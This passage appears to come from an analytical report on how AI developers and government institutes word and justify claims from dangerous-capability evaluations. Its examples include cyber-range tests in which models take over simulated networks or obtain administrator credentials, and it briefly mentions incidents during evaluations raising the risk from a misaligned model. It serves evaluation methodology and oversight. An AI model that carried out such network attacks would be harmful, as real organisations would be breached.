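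### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, uses this definition. For each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, signatories must model how the harm could happen and then estimate its probability and severity. They must use state-of-the-art methods and take into account their model evaluations and any serious incidents.

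A capability result alone doesn't meet this requirement, which makes the Code unusual. But the Code doesn't require a number. Signatories may give a probability distribution, a score such as "moderate", or a matrix entry that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. The verbal options are easier to defend but harder to check. One developer might call a 2% chance "unlikely" and another might use the same word for a 20% chance, and a regulator who saw only the word couldn't tell which was meant.

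### Are the numbers worth publishing?

The main objection to publishing numbers is that they look more precise than they are. Suppose each of SaferAI's four factors is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, independently of the others. The estimate of total damage could then be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. Multiplying the four best guesses would also underestimate the average over all the possibilities by a factor of nearly eight. Murray and colleagues deal with this by drawing thousands of random values for each factor and reporting the whole distribution, but readers tend to remember one figure.

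*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, argues that finding out whether AI increases biological risk requires both a sound theory of how it would do so and a robust way to test that theory. If the theory leaves out the route an attacker would take, more precise estimates for the steps it includes won't make up for the omission.

The main argument for numerical estimates is that verbal ratings have the same weaknesses but make them harder to see. A developer who calls a risk "low" has also made assumptions about how many people will try to cause harm and how often they will succeed, but readers can't check them. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific estimates lets experts find where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may discover that one expects ten attackers and the other a thousand. Nuclear power and other dangerous industries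 moved from verbal to numerical risk assessment for similar reasons. However, engineers have failure records for reactor valves, and valves don't adapt to safeguards as attackers do.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions at this stage. They are more confident in comparisons, which is reasonable because if they have overestimated the number of attackers tenfold both with and without AI, the ratio between the two risks is still right. But a government can't decide how much to spend from the ratio alone, since five times a negligible risk may still be negligible.

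How precise a probability estimate needs to be depends on how bad the harm would be compared with the precaution against it. Suppose a precaution would remove the risk of a large human-caused epidemic for a year. If that risk is 0.3%, the precaution is worth taking when the epidemic would be more than 333 times as bad as the precaution. If the risk is 1.5%, the threshold falls to 67 times. A precaution a thousandth as bad as the epidemic is worth taking at either figure, and one a tenth as bad isn't worth taking at either. The experts' uncertainty changes the decision only when the epidemic would be between 67 and 333 times as bad as the precaution.

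## Published reports: how their claims compare with their evidence

Few people who rely on dangerous capability evaluations see the trials themselves; most read a sentence or two in a model report or in an article about the report. Samadi (2026) argues in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that a test score starts to matter when a report turns it into a claim about what the model can do or whether the developer should release it. Several auditors have checked whether model reports let readers judge if the scores support such claims.

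### What a full report would contain

STREAM, the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, test construction and grading, elicitation, performance, baselines, and interpretation. Meeting the minimum version of a criterion earns half a point, and meeting the fuller version earns a full point. Some criteria apply only to tests graded by humans and others only to tests graded by software, so no test has to meet all 28.

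Four of the criteria matter most for working out which claim a result supports:

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-in and rule-out results | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | Which scores would count, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
| Elicitation | A list of the methods | Details such as prompt design, token limits and sampling settings |
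| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs as well |
| Falsification | What results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered them in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider |

McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum score to be the most useful statistics in most cases. The mean is closer to a frequency claim, while the maximum supports a possibility claim. In one of their invented examples, a model averages 47.3% and scores 68.8% in its best run, and the developer distinguishes the two claims by concluding that the model is "sometimes capable of providing expert-level responses, though not reliably".

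The falsification criterion is probably the hardest to meet. In its example, a developer tells the British and American institutes before testing that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five things happen, one of which is that novices improve by 30 percentage points or more. A developer that had done this couldn't later reinterpret an awkward result without anyone noticing.

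STREAM rates only the reporting, so a report can get full marks for a badly flawed test if readers can see the flaws. A developer who withholds details for security reasons can still get credit if an independent party sees them and vouches for them in the report.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the checklist. They were among the most detailed of their time, so the industry as a whole would probably have done worse.

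Reed and colleagues rated each chemical or biological benchmark separately. The best-documented benchmark in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for the best-documented one in the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 for the best-documented one in the Gemini report.

Developers could have improved their reports a lot by copying one another. Sixteen of 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one report. For example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology test but left out human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no intervals. No report met the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question, full details of elicitation, and a concrete account of what results would have falsified its conclusions.

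The same virology test shows why it matters which version of a test a report uses. The test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols, and OpenAI used a version in which the model picks the one correct answer from a list. On that version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests that OpenAI's models hadn't improved at this skill. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. When SecureBio used it, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. A reader who knew only that the models had tied on "a virology test" would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it.

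Missing baselines can mislead in the same way. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and might have matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts took the harder version of the test.

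Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings involve judgment. Two of them rated most of the benchmarks independently, all three settled disagreements together, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. They looked only at the benchmarks in three reports from a few months of 2025. They have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time.

### Results without reasons

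A report can describe a test in full and still not explain why the results mean the model is safe. Stein-Perlman (2025) made this complaint about the same generation of models in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. But o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and was close to the ceiling on the fourth. Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI hadn't explained why these results put o3 just below the High threshold rather than above it.

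The cyber results had a similar gap between claim and evidence. OpenAI said that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, but its research agent, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what share would be sufficient. Anthropic had written of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one biology benchmark was saturated and could no longer rule anything out. In the Claude 4 report, Anthropic said that its models were below the threshold on that benchmark but didn't mention its earlier judgment.

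Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies' elicitation was poor, and gave three examples, which were admittedly cherry-picked:

- On some AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 out of Sonnet 3.6.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%.
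- Google DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it allowed the model several attempts.

The third example differs from the others because its two scores measure different things. One is close to a single-trial success rate and the other to pass@k, so both may be accurate. The Meta example shows that a conclusion can be right even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta's model didn't have dangerous cyber abilities, but that the tests were run too badly to establish this.

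Some of the replies defended the companies. One commenter found Anthropic's high thresholds reasonable because the tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a high score is weak evidence of how useful a model would be in practice. This is a fair reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger, but it doesn't help the reports much, because if the tests measure real usefulness so poorly, low scores aren't good evidence of safety either. The same commenter couldn't see why, on this view, Anthropic had treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Claude Sonnet 4 as safe.

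Another commenter had used Sonnet 4 to find zero-days and told anyone who couldn't do the same that "it's your skill issue". This supports the complaint about elicitation, but the commenter gave no details that anyone could check. A third asked, "So what?" Stein-Perlman replied, "I don't know", and didn't expect test results to affect companies' decisions much. But OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and added safeguards because of its test results. It matters more that outsiders can follow the reasoning when results drive decisions like these.

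### Audits of 2026 reports

By 2026, many of the tests had become too easy for the models, and developers were relying more on judgment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so the company based its conclusion about the model's abilities, and therefore about the risk, mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

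A survey like this doesn't support a frequency claim, because it collects sixteen people's opinions of the model rather than results from repeated trials, and people who work for the same company may share blind spots. But staff can judge how the model does on real research, which a saturated benchmark can't measure. The survey is reasonable evidence if readers know that the conclusion depends on it. METR's review may have changed the document, because METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in the ways the review anticipated.

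In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic for "solid evaluations" of autonomous AI research with "strong elicitation". This is compatible with METR's finding, because a sound test can still be too easy to give a conclusive answer. The institute also asked Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

Outsiders couldn't repeat every test even if the reporting were complete. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, some headline results depend on internal tools, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public. The analysis found similar practices across the industry, but also found that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination and comparisons between models than OpenAI and Google did in the system cards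 it reviewed.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is one of the better-worded documents of the year. The British and American government institutes published it on July 23, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, when Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights.

Kimi K3 took over the whole of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that the model "is capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". They limited this claim to cases where someone directs the model to attack and gives it initial access to the network. They also listed ways the simulated network is easier to attack than a real company's, such as its lack of defenders.

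UK AISI had written almost the same sentence in April about Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten attempts. Both are sound possibility claims, but a reader can't use them to tell which model is more dangerous. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so the 95% interval for its true rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. The most reliable models had succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI state Kimi K3's rate prominently, in the sentence just before the "capable of" claim.

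The institutes also wrote that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the best American models, a claim that is better supported. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for those models. On ExploitBench, it didn't run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, but this probably made little difference to the comparison, since Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

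The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is the least supported number in the assessment. The institutes based it on ExploitBench alone because the way the model was hosted meant they could run only some of their tests. They explained this and gave the estimate a wider confidence interval than those of other models. One caption loosely treats the ExploitBench score as a "success rate", but the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% without achieving a full exploit in any task.

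### Ten sentences from current reports

The ten sentences below come from the institutes' posts and from reports by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (2026). The oldest, from 2025, is about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest is from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which is about Kimi K3's successor. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the counts for one of the ranges.

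The sample illustrates different kinds of claim but doesn't show how common each kind is. Several sentences come from summaries, so the fourth column covers what a reader learns alongside each sentence, not everything in the document.

| Sentence | Claim | Evidence | Trials and conditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3: "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" | Possibility | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 runs, 100 million tokens each, access supplied, no defenders | One range stands for many systems |
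| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3: "achieved ACE [arbitrary code execution] on 0/41 samples" | Frequency | ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in one JavaScript engine | None |
| AISI on Mythos Preview: "could not complete our operational technology focused cyber range" | Null result | Cooling Tower | 100 million tokens per run | Number of runs |
| AISI on Kimi K3.1 Pro: "performs comparably to Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5" | Comparison of frequencies | Three new ranges | On one range, 3 of 10 runs against 2 of 10 | Too few runs to show that the rates are close |
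| Anthropic on Mythos 5: "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" | Possibility, for a person with the model | Expert judgment and trials, including one with ten chemists | Safeguards off | How much uplift, and for how many such actors |
| Anthropic on Mythos 5: "well below the capability level of our human engineers" | Absence of an ability | The trend across models, and METR's tests | No counts | No scale for "well below" |
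| Anthropic on Sonnet 5: "significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5" | Comparison | Cyber evaluations, four of them reported in depth | No counts | How capable either model is |
| OpenAI on Astra in August: "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | State of the evidence | A few days of internal tests, and expert assessments | No counts | How likely the capabilities are |
| OpenAI on Astra in September: "our first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability" | Possibility, as the threshold defines it | ExploitBench and attacks on two hardened products | Goal, source code and tools supplied | The threshold requires "many" systems |
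| Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Stein-Perlman quotes it: "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" | Limit on a frequency | Six multiple-choice tests, and red-teaming | No comparison with people | How often it does enable progress |

AISI reported its null result on Cooling Tower well. It added that the failure didn't necessarily mean Mythos Preview was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A reader who knew only about the failure might have concluded that power plants were safe from the model.

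The Gemini sentence denies only that the model helps "consistently or completely", so it would be true even of a model that got novices past nine bottlenecks in ten. Google DeepMind's later wording, as recorded in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, is more useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the higher Critical Capability Level. From this, readers can tell roughly how close the model was to the higher level, but they need to know where Google set both levels to understand what that means in practice.

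AISI's claim that the two models perform "comparably" needs more data than ten runs of each. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three and Mythos 5 in two, and a 95% interval for the difference runs from 26 percentage points in Mythos 5's favor to 44 in Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Even with 36 runs of each model, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way. AISI also had results from other ranges, and its broader conclusion, that open models are still some months behind the best closed ones, doesn't require the two rates to be equal. In the subtitle of its post, AISI makes the stronger claim that Kimi K3.1 Pro "matches" Mythos 5.

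Developers' summaries contain many comparisons. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1, for example, says that Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 have the "strongest overall cyber capabilities" of any model the company has released. Such claims are fairly easy to support, because a developer can run the same tests on each model. But a model's rank doesn't show whether it is dangerous, since the strongest of several weak models may be harmless and a model much weaker than Mythos 5 may still be dangerous.

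Developers can also choose safeguards by comparing models. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 protections similar to those on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which it considers more capable. This is sensible as long as the Opus protections are adequate. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which developers compare each model with an increasingly capable predecessor, and nobody notices that the absolute level of capability has become a concern.

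The sentence about Mythos 5 and well-resourced attackers begins with "we think", which correctly presents it as a judgment. In the same passage, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". That phrase shows that the decision was close, which "cannot rule out" does not. Readers would still need the threshold's exact wording to see how a model can significantly help well-resourced attackers and yet stay below it.

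None of the ten sentences is a probability claim. The Mythos 5.1 report does contain one, but it is about harm from a misaligned model, not from misuse. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. The change is more informative than the rating, because "low" is given without a number or a time period.

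### How the wording changes in retelling

In its April post on Mythos Preview, AISI wrote that its ranges had no active defenders, so it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that AISI had "found" that the model "can’t reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks".

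AISI hadn't tested Mythos Preview on any such networks and had made no claim about how often it would succeed against them. Without any trials, the success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The article turned this lack of evidence into a claim about frequency by using the word "reliably", which makes its version sound cautious. It later quotes AISI's sentence accurately, so a reader who got that far could spot the difference.

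The article's claim may be roughly right. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. In AISI's later tests, on ranges with defenses such as real-time antivirus and patched machines, Mythos 5 finished one range in two of ten runs and never finished Zero Energy. These results are some evidence about Mythos Preview, but AISI didn't have them in April.

News reports differed in how they presented the Kimi K3 assessment. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, compared Kimi K3's "overall score" of 32.2% with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Both figures are ExploitBench scores, which cover one kind of task on one piece of software. Calling 32.2% an overall score is an understandable mistake, because the institutes' own chart of overall ability used the same benchmark for Kimi K3. TechInformed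 left the success rate out of its headline about the simulated attack, but gave it in the article's second sentence and noted there that the network was deliberately vulnerable. The Decoder quoted the "capable of" sentence with both of its conditions.

Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* says that the model "can find and weaponize software vulnerabilities in 88.4% of attempts", compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. The sentence mixes a possibility claim with a frequency claim and leaves out which software the model attacked, how many attempts it made and what counted as success. The tenfold difference may well be real if both models were tested the same way, but 88.4% isn't the chance that Fable 5 will break into whatever program a user chooses. If the safeguards were off during the test, as they usually are when developers measure capabilities, it isn't the rate for the public version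 either.

A retelling can also be closer to the evidence than the original. OpenAI wrote that Astra could exploit unknown flaws across "many" well-protected systems, but described successful attacks on only two hardened products. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) changed "many" to "multiple", which describes two products more accurately, and kept the condition that Astra needs the appropriate tools and access. However, it presented the changed wording as the meaning of the Critical designation, while OpenAI's definition requires "many".

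## How to phrase and check each kind of claim

People who repeat a claim are less likely to drop the test's conditions if the original sentence contains them. No standards body has published standard wording for claims about dangerous capabilities, so the sentences and checks in this table are a proposal. P is the protocol, as before.

| Claim | Proposed sentence | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | "M succeeded at least once in n trials under P." | Reproduce the success |
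| Frequency | "M succeeded in k of n trials under P (95% interval a to b), with budget B and safeguards S. We excluded e trials because of R." | Recount the logs, then rerun the test |
| Null result | "M had no success in n trials under P. Success rates above x are unlikely under P." | Run a positive control |
| Probability | "We estimate a chance of x (range a to b) that actors G will cause harm H with M's help during period T, assuming D." | Get an outside review, and score the forecasts that resolve |

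Most of the facts that fill the blanks come from published guidance.

### What the guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST requested comments on AI 800-2, a draft about automated benchmark tests whose last part covers analysis and reporting. NIST advises evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond a benchmark's intended scope, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026). NIST considers automated benchmarks less suitable for tests that involve people, and on November 24 it requested comments on a separate draft about those tests, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

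NAAIMES, the international network of government institutes, left out how to interpret results from its best-practice document, so evaluators have more official guidance on running a test than on writing the sentence that summarizes it.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), comes closer to filling this gap. ISED wants evaluators to state why they ran the test, how they measured the result, which model and settings they tested, how uncertain the result is, and whether they have a conflict of interest. They should also describe the context of use. A test might represent a typical user who asks once, or a malicious one who asks the same question in hundreds of different ways. Any description of P should include this difference, because it determines whether a reader needs the single-trial success rate or pass@k.

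Evaluators often leave out much more basic facts. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used 52 papers to list what should accompany a published result, then built a tool that checks public results against part of the list. They applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. The tool covers AI benchmarks in general, so the figures may not hold for dangerous capability tests.

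### Reporting a success

The possibility claim for the invented institute's model would be, "M read the protected file at least once in 100 trials, with its safeguards off, on a simulated network with known weaknesses and no defenders."

The past tense in "M succeeded" is deliberate because it reports only what happened, while "M can" extends the result to occasions that nobody tested. Writers may still use "can" if they give their reason for generalizing, such as the similarity between the tested network and others.

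In a possibility sentence, n should include every attempt at the task. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators who adjust a protocol between runs document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Suppose the institute had made 200 runs while improving its prompts, and then the 100 that it reported. The possibility sentence should give n as 300, because the reader wants to know how much effort it took to get a success, while the frequency sentence should give n as 100, because only those runs used the final protocol.

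The quickest way to reproduce a success is to rerun what the model produced. If M wrote an exploit, an outsider can run it on a fresh copy of the server and read the log for signs of human help. New trials of the model are a weaker test of a possibility claim. Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, ten new attempts would all fail about 35% of the time, and those failures would not disprove the original success.

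Cancer researchers have long separated possibility from probability. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, identifies hazards, which are things that can cause cancer under some circumstances. Its classification doesn't measure risk, which is the probability of cancer at a given level of exposure. In 2015, IARC put processed meat in Group 1, the same group as tobacco smoking, because the evidence that it causes cancer was convincing. But the World Health Organization cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year from diets high in processed meat, compared with about a million from tobacco.

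IARC had defined its terms carefully, but few people read the definitions, and many headlines compared bacon with cigarettes. A developer who publishes a possibility claim should state the claim's limit right next to it: "This result is not an estimate of how likely an attack is."

### Reporting a rate

The institute would state its frequency claim as "M read the file in 3 of 100 trials (95% interval 0.6% to 8.5%), with a limit of $50 per trial and safeguards off. We excluded no trials."

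ISED says almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives an interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly has an overlapping interval, so the results may give no statistical reason to think it is better. That is true of 83 and 87, but intervals can also overlap when the difference is statistically significant, as they would for scores of 83 and 94. A report that compares two models should therefore give a confidence interval for the difference between their scores.

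Readers also need to know which tasks an interval covers. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes a February 2026 publication on statistical models, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose M attacks each of ten servers ten times, always captures five of them and never captures the other five. Its success rate on these ten servers is 50%, with very little uncertainty. But the institute has a sample of only ten from the wider population of similar servers, so the interval for that population runs from 19% to 81%. More attempts on the same ten servers would hardly narrow it.

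When NIST compared 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. So a developer may be justified in saying that a model is "better on this benchmark" but not that it is "better at tasks like these". NIST also demonstrates the generalized linear mixed model, which often gives narrower intervals by estimating each question's difficulty along with each AI model's ability. This method relies on extra assumptions about the questions, and NIST wants evaluators to disclose those assumptions. It suits a benchmark with hundreds of questions better than a handful of cyber ranges.

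The budget should include the number of attempts, and testers should set it before they start. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend reporting results at attempt budgets chosen in advance. Otherwise, testers can keep trying until something works and then report whichever number of attempts looks best.

In their review, Ulurmak and Kurban recorded the target model, judge, assumed access and attempt budget for each attack result. When those details were missing, they kept only a narrower, qualitative claim. Readers can do the same. For example, the claim that Claude Fable 5 weaponizes flaws "in 88.4% of attempts" supports only the conclusion that it probably did much better than Claude Opus 4.8 on the same test.

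An average can also hide whether a model fails the same tasks every time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should report how much results vary between runs of each task, and shouldn't present a single run as proof of reliable capability. The researchers tested 14 models with five runs per task and found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability had improved only slightly.

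Under the proposed rule for exclusions, testers should decide before the first run which faults will disqualify a trial. They should then report how many trials started, how many finished, and the result with the lost trials counted as failures.

To check a frequency claim, an outsider should first recount the results in the logs. In the institute's test, that means reading a random sample of the 97 failures and all three successes, because one false success would cut the rate by a third. The Princeton researchers support releasing transcripts for a related reason. They read the transcripts of a customer-service test and found wrong charges and refunds that accuracy scores alone would have hidden.

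A rerun can test whether a success rate holds up only if it includes enough attempts. Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten new attempts could produce from zero to eight successes without differing significantly from that result. If both tests had 100 attempts and the first had 30 successes, that range would be about 18 to 44.

Independent reruns are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. Some of these differences may come from different settings, so P has to be specific enough for someone else to follow.

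### Reporting a failure

If M had failed every trial, the sentences would be: "M did not read the file in any of 100 trials under P. Its success rate under P is unlikely to be above 3%."

"Unlikely" needs a fixed meaning, and here it refers to rates above the usual 95% limit for a test with no successes. Strictly, that limit describes how such tests turn out, not the probability that M's own rate is low. But a reader who began by treating every rate as equally likely should, after 100 failures, be 95% sure that the rate is below 2.92%, which is close to the usual limit of 2.95%.

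The second "under P" is easy to cut, but without it the sentence also covers better prompts, larger budgets and stolen copies of the model, none of which the institute tested.

A third sentence should report the positive control: "Model N, which has captured similar servers before, succeeded in 90 of 100 trials of the same test." If the testers ran no positive control, they should say so.

Sometimes no model has completed a task yet, so none can serve as a control for all of it. This was true of AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system until May 2026. In such cases, testers can use two partial checks. If a skilled person completes the task, the target is beatable. If a weaker model completes an easier version through the same software, the connection between model and target works. Neither check shows that the prompts and budget were good enough to draw out a rare ability,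 so a null result is weaker evidence than it would be with a full control.

### Reporting a probability of harm

A probability claim needs facts that no capability test supplies. CSIS lists what an evaluation of danger should measure, including the harmful outcome, the actor and the resources that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model weakens, and the human work and physical constraints that remain. The proposed sentence adds a period, a range and the assumptions, so that people can check the estimate later. For example:

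"We estimate a 2% chance (range 0.5% to 6%) that criminals will use M to shut down a hospital's computers for at least a day during 2027. This assumes public access, the current safeguards and about 50 serious attempts."

CSIS also wants to know how much risk the model adds beyond what an actor could do with existing tools. The developer should therefore estimate the chance that the same criminals would succeed without M. If that chance is 1.5%, most of the 2% isn't due to M.

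The developer's confidence in the estimate is separate from the likelihood being estimated. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses one scale for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US intelligence analysts, forbids stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to keep readers from confusing the two. A developer who follows this rule would add a separate sentence, such as "We have low confidence in this estimate, because the number of attempts is a guess."

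In IPCC reports, a finding with a likelihood term has high or very high confidence unless otherwise stated. Few estimates of harm from AI would meet that standard. That is a good reason to state low confidence prominently, but not to withhold an estimate, because developers have to make release decisions before better evidence arrives.

The two organizations also give the same words different meanings:

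| Term | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

A 3% risk is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but it is "remote" on the intelligence scale, where neither of the other terms applies. If a model report uses "unlikely" without specifying a scale, the word could have the meaning from either scale or a different one.

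Readers disagree even more when they have no scale. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, then deputy head of the office that produced the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. A State Department official told Kent he had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

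Readers can misinterpret probability terms even when a scale defining them has been published. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people read the IPCC's terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared with the term. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the intelligence directive's terms on 924 people in 2019. People's interpretations matched the directive 66% of the time when the range was in brackets beside the term, compared with 32% when they saw no range. Putting the ranges in a separate table, one click away, didn't help much.

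Probability words are also too coarse for rare disasters. The scale that intelligence analysts use starts at 1%, so it has no word for the 0.3% annual risk that the median expert gave for a large human-caused epidemic. A number such as "about 3 in 1,000 per year" is clearer.

The first step in checking a probability claim is an outside review of its structure, like METR's review of part of Anthropic's risk report. A reviewer can ask whether the estimate leaves out a route to the harm, counts the same safeguard twice, or treats attackers as independent when they share techniques.

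Then somebody should score the forecasts that resolve. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Nobody can usefully score a single 0.3% forecast, but a developer can publish forecasts of more common events that depend on the same assumptions, such as hospitals reporting attacks in which criminals used AI. Suppose it gives each of 40 independent events a 5% chance, and eight happen. If the forecasts were right, the chance of eight or more happening would be less than 0.1%, so the developer probably underestimates attackers. The developer has to settle in advance who decides whether an event counts, because victims don't report every attack. Good scores on common events don't guarantee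 good forecasts of rare ones.

### The Zero Energy result, rewritten

AISI announced in a headline that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "solve Zero Energy", its hardened cyber range. The same result can be split into two claims and a statement of what remains unknown:

- **Possibility:** "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each obtained a scrambled copy of the administrator's password for the research systems of Zero Energy, a simulated company network, at least once in 12 runs. Their cyber safeguards were off, nobody responded to alerts, and a configuration error in effect gave them a foothold inside the network."
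- **Frequency:** "Under these conditions, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs (95% interval 74% to 100%). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12 (62% to 99.8%), counting as a failure one run that an infrastructure fault cut short."
- **Unknown:** "These runs do not show how likely either model is to help someone break into a real company. We did not measure how many attackers would try, how often safeguards would stop them, how they would get a foothold, or how often a security team would catch them."

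A complete version would add a table of the other conditions, including the token limit and the missing patches. The foothold has to stay in the main sentence because it changes what the models did. If AISI later tests the models from outside the network, the success rate may be much lower. The possibility sentence would still be true because it describes runs that already happened.

The result is relevant to the probability of harm. Someone who thought no model could get from a foothold to a hardened company's research systems should now expect more attackers to succeed at that stage. How much the overall probability should rise depends on the four things AISI didn't measure.

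### Objections

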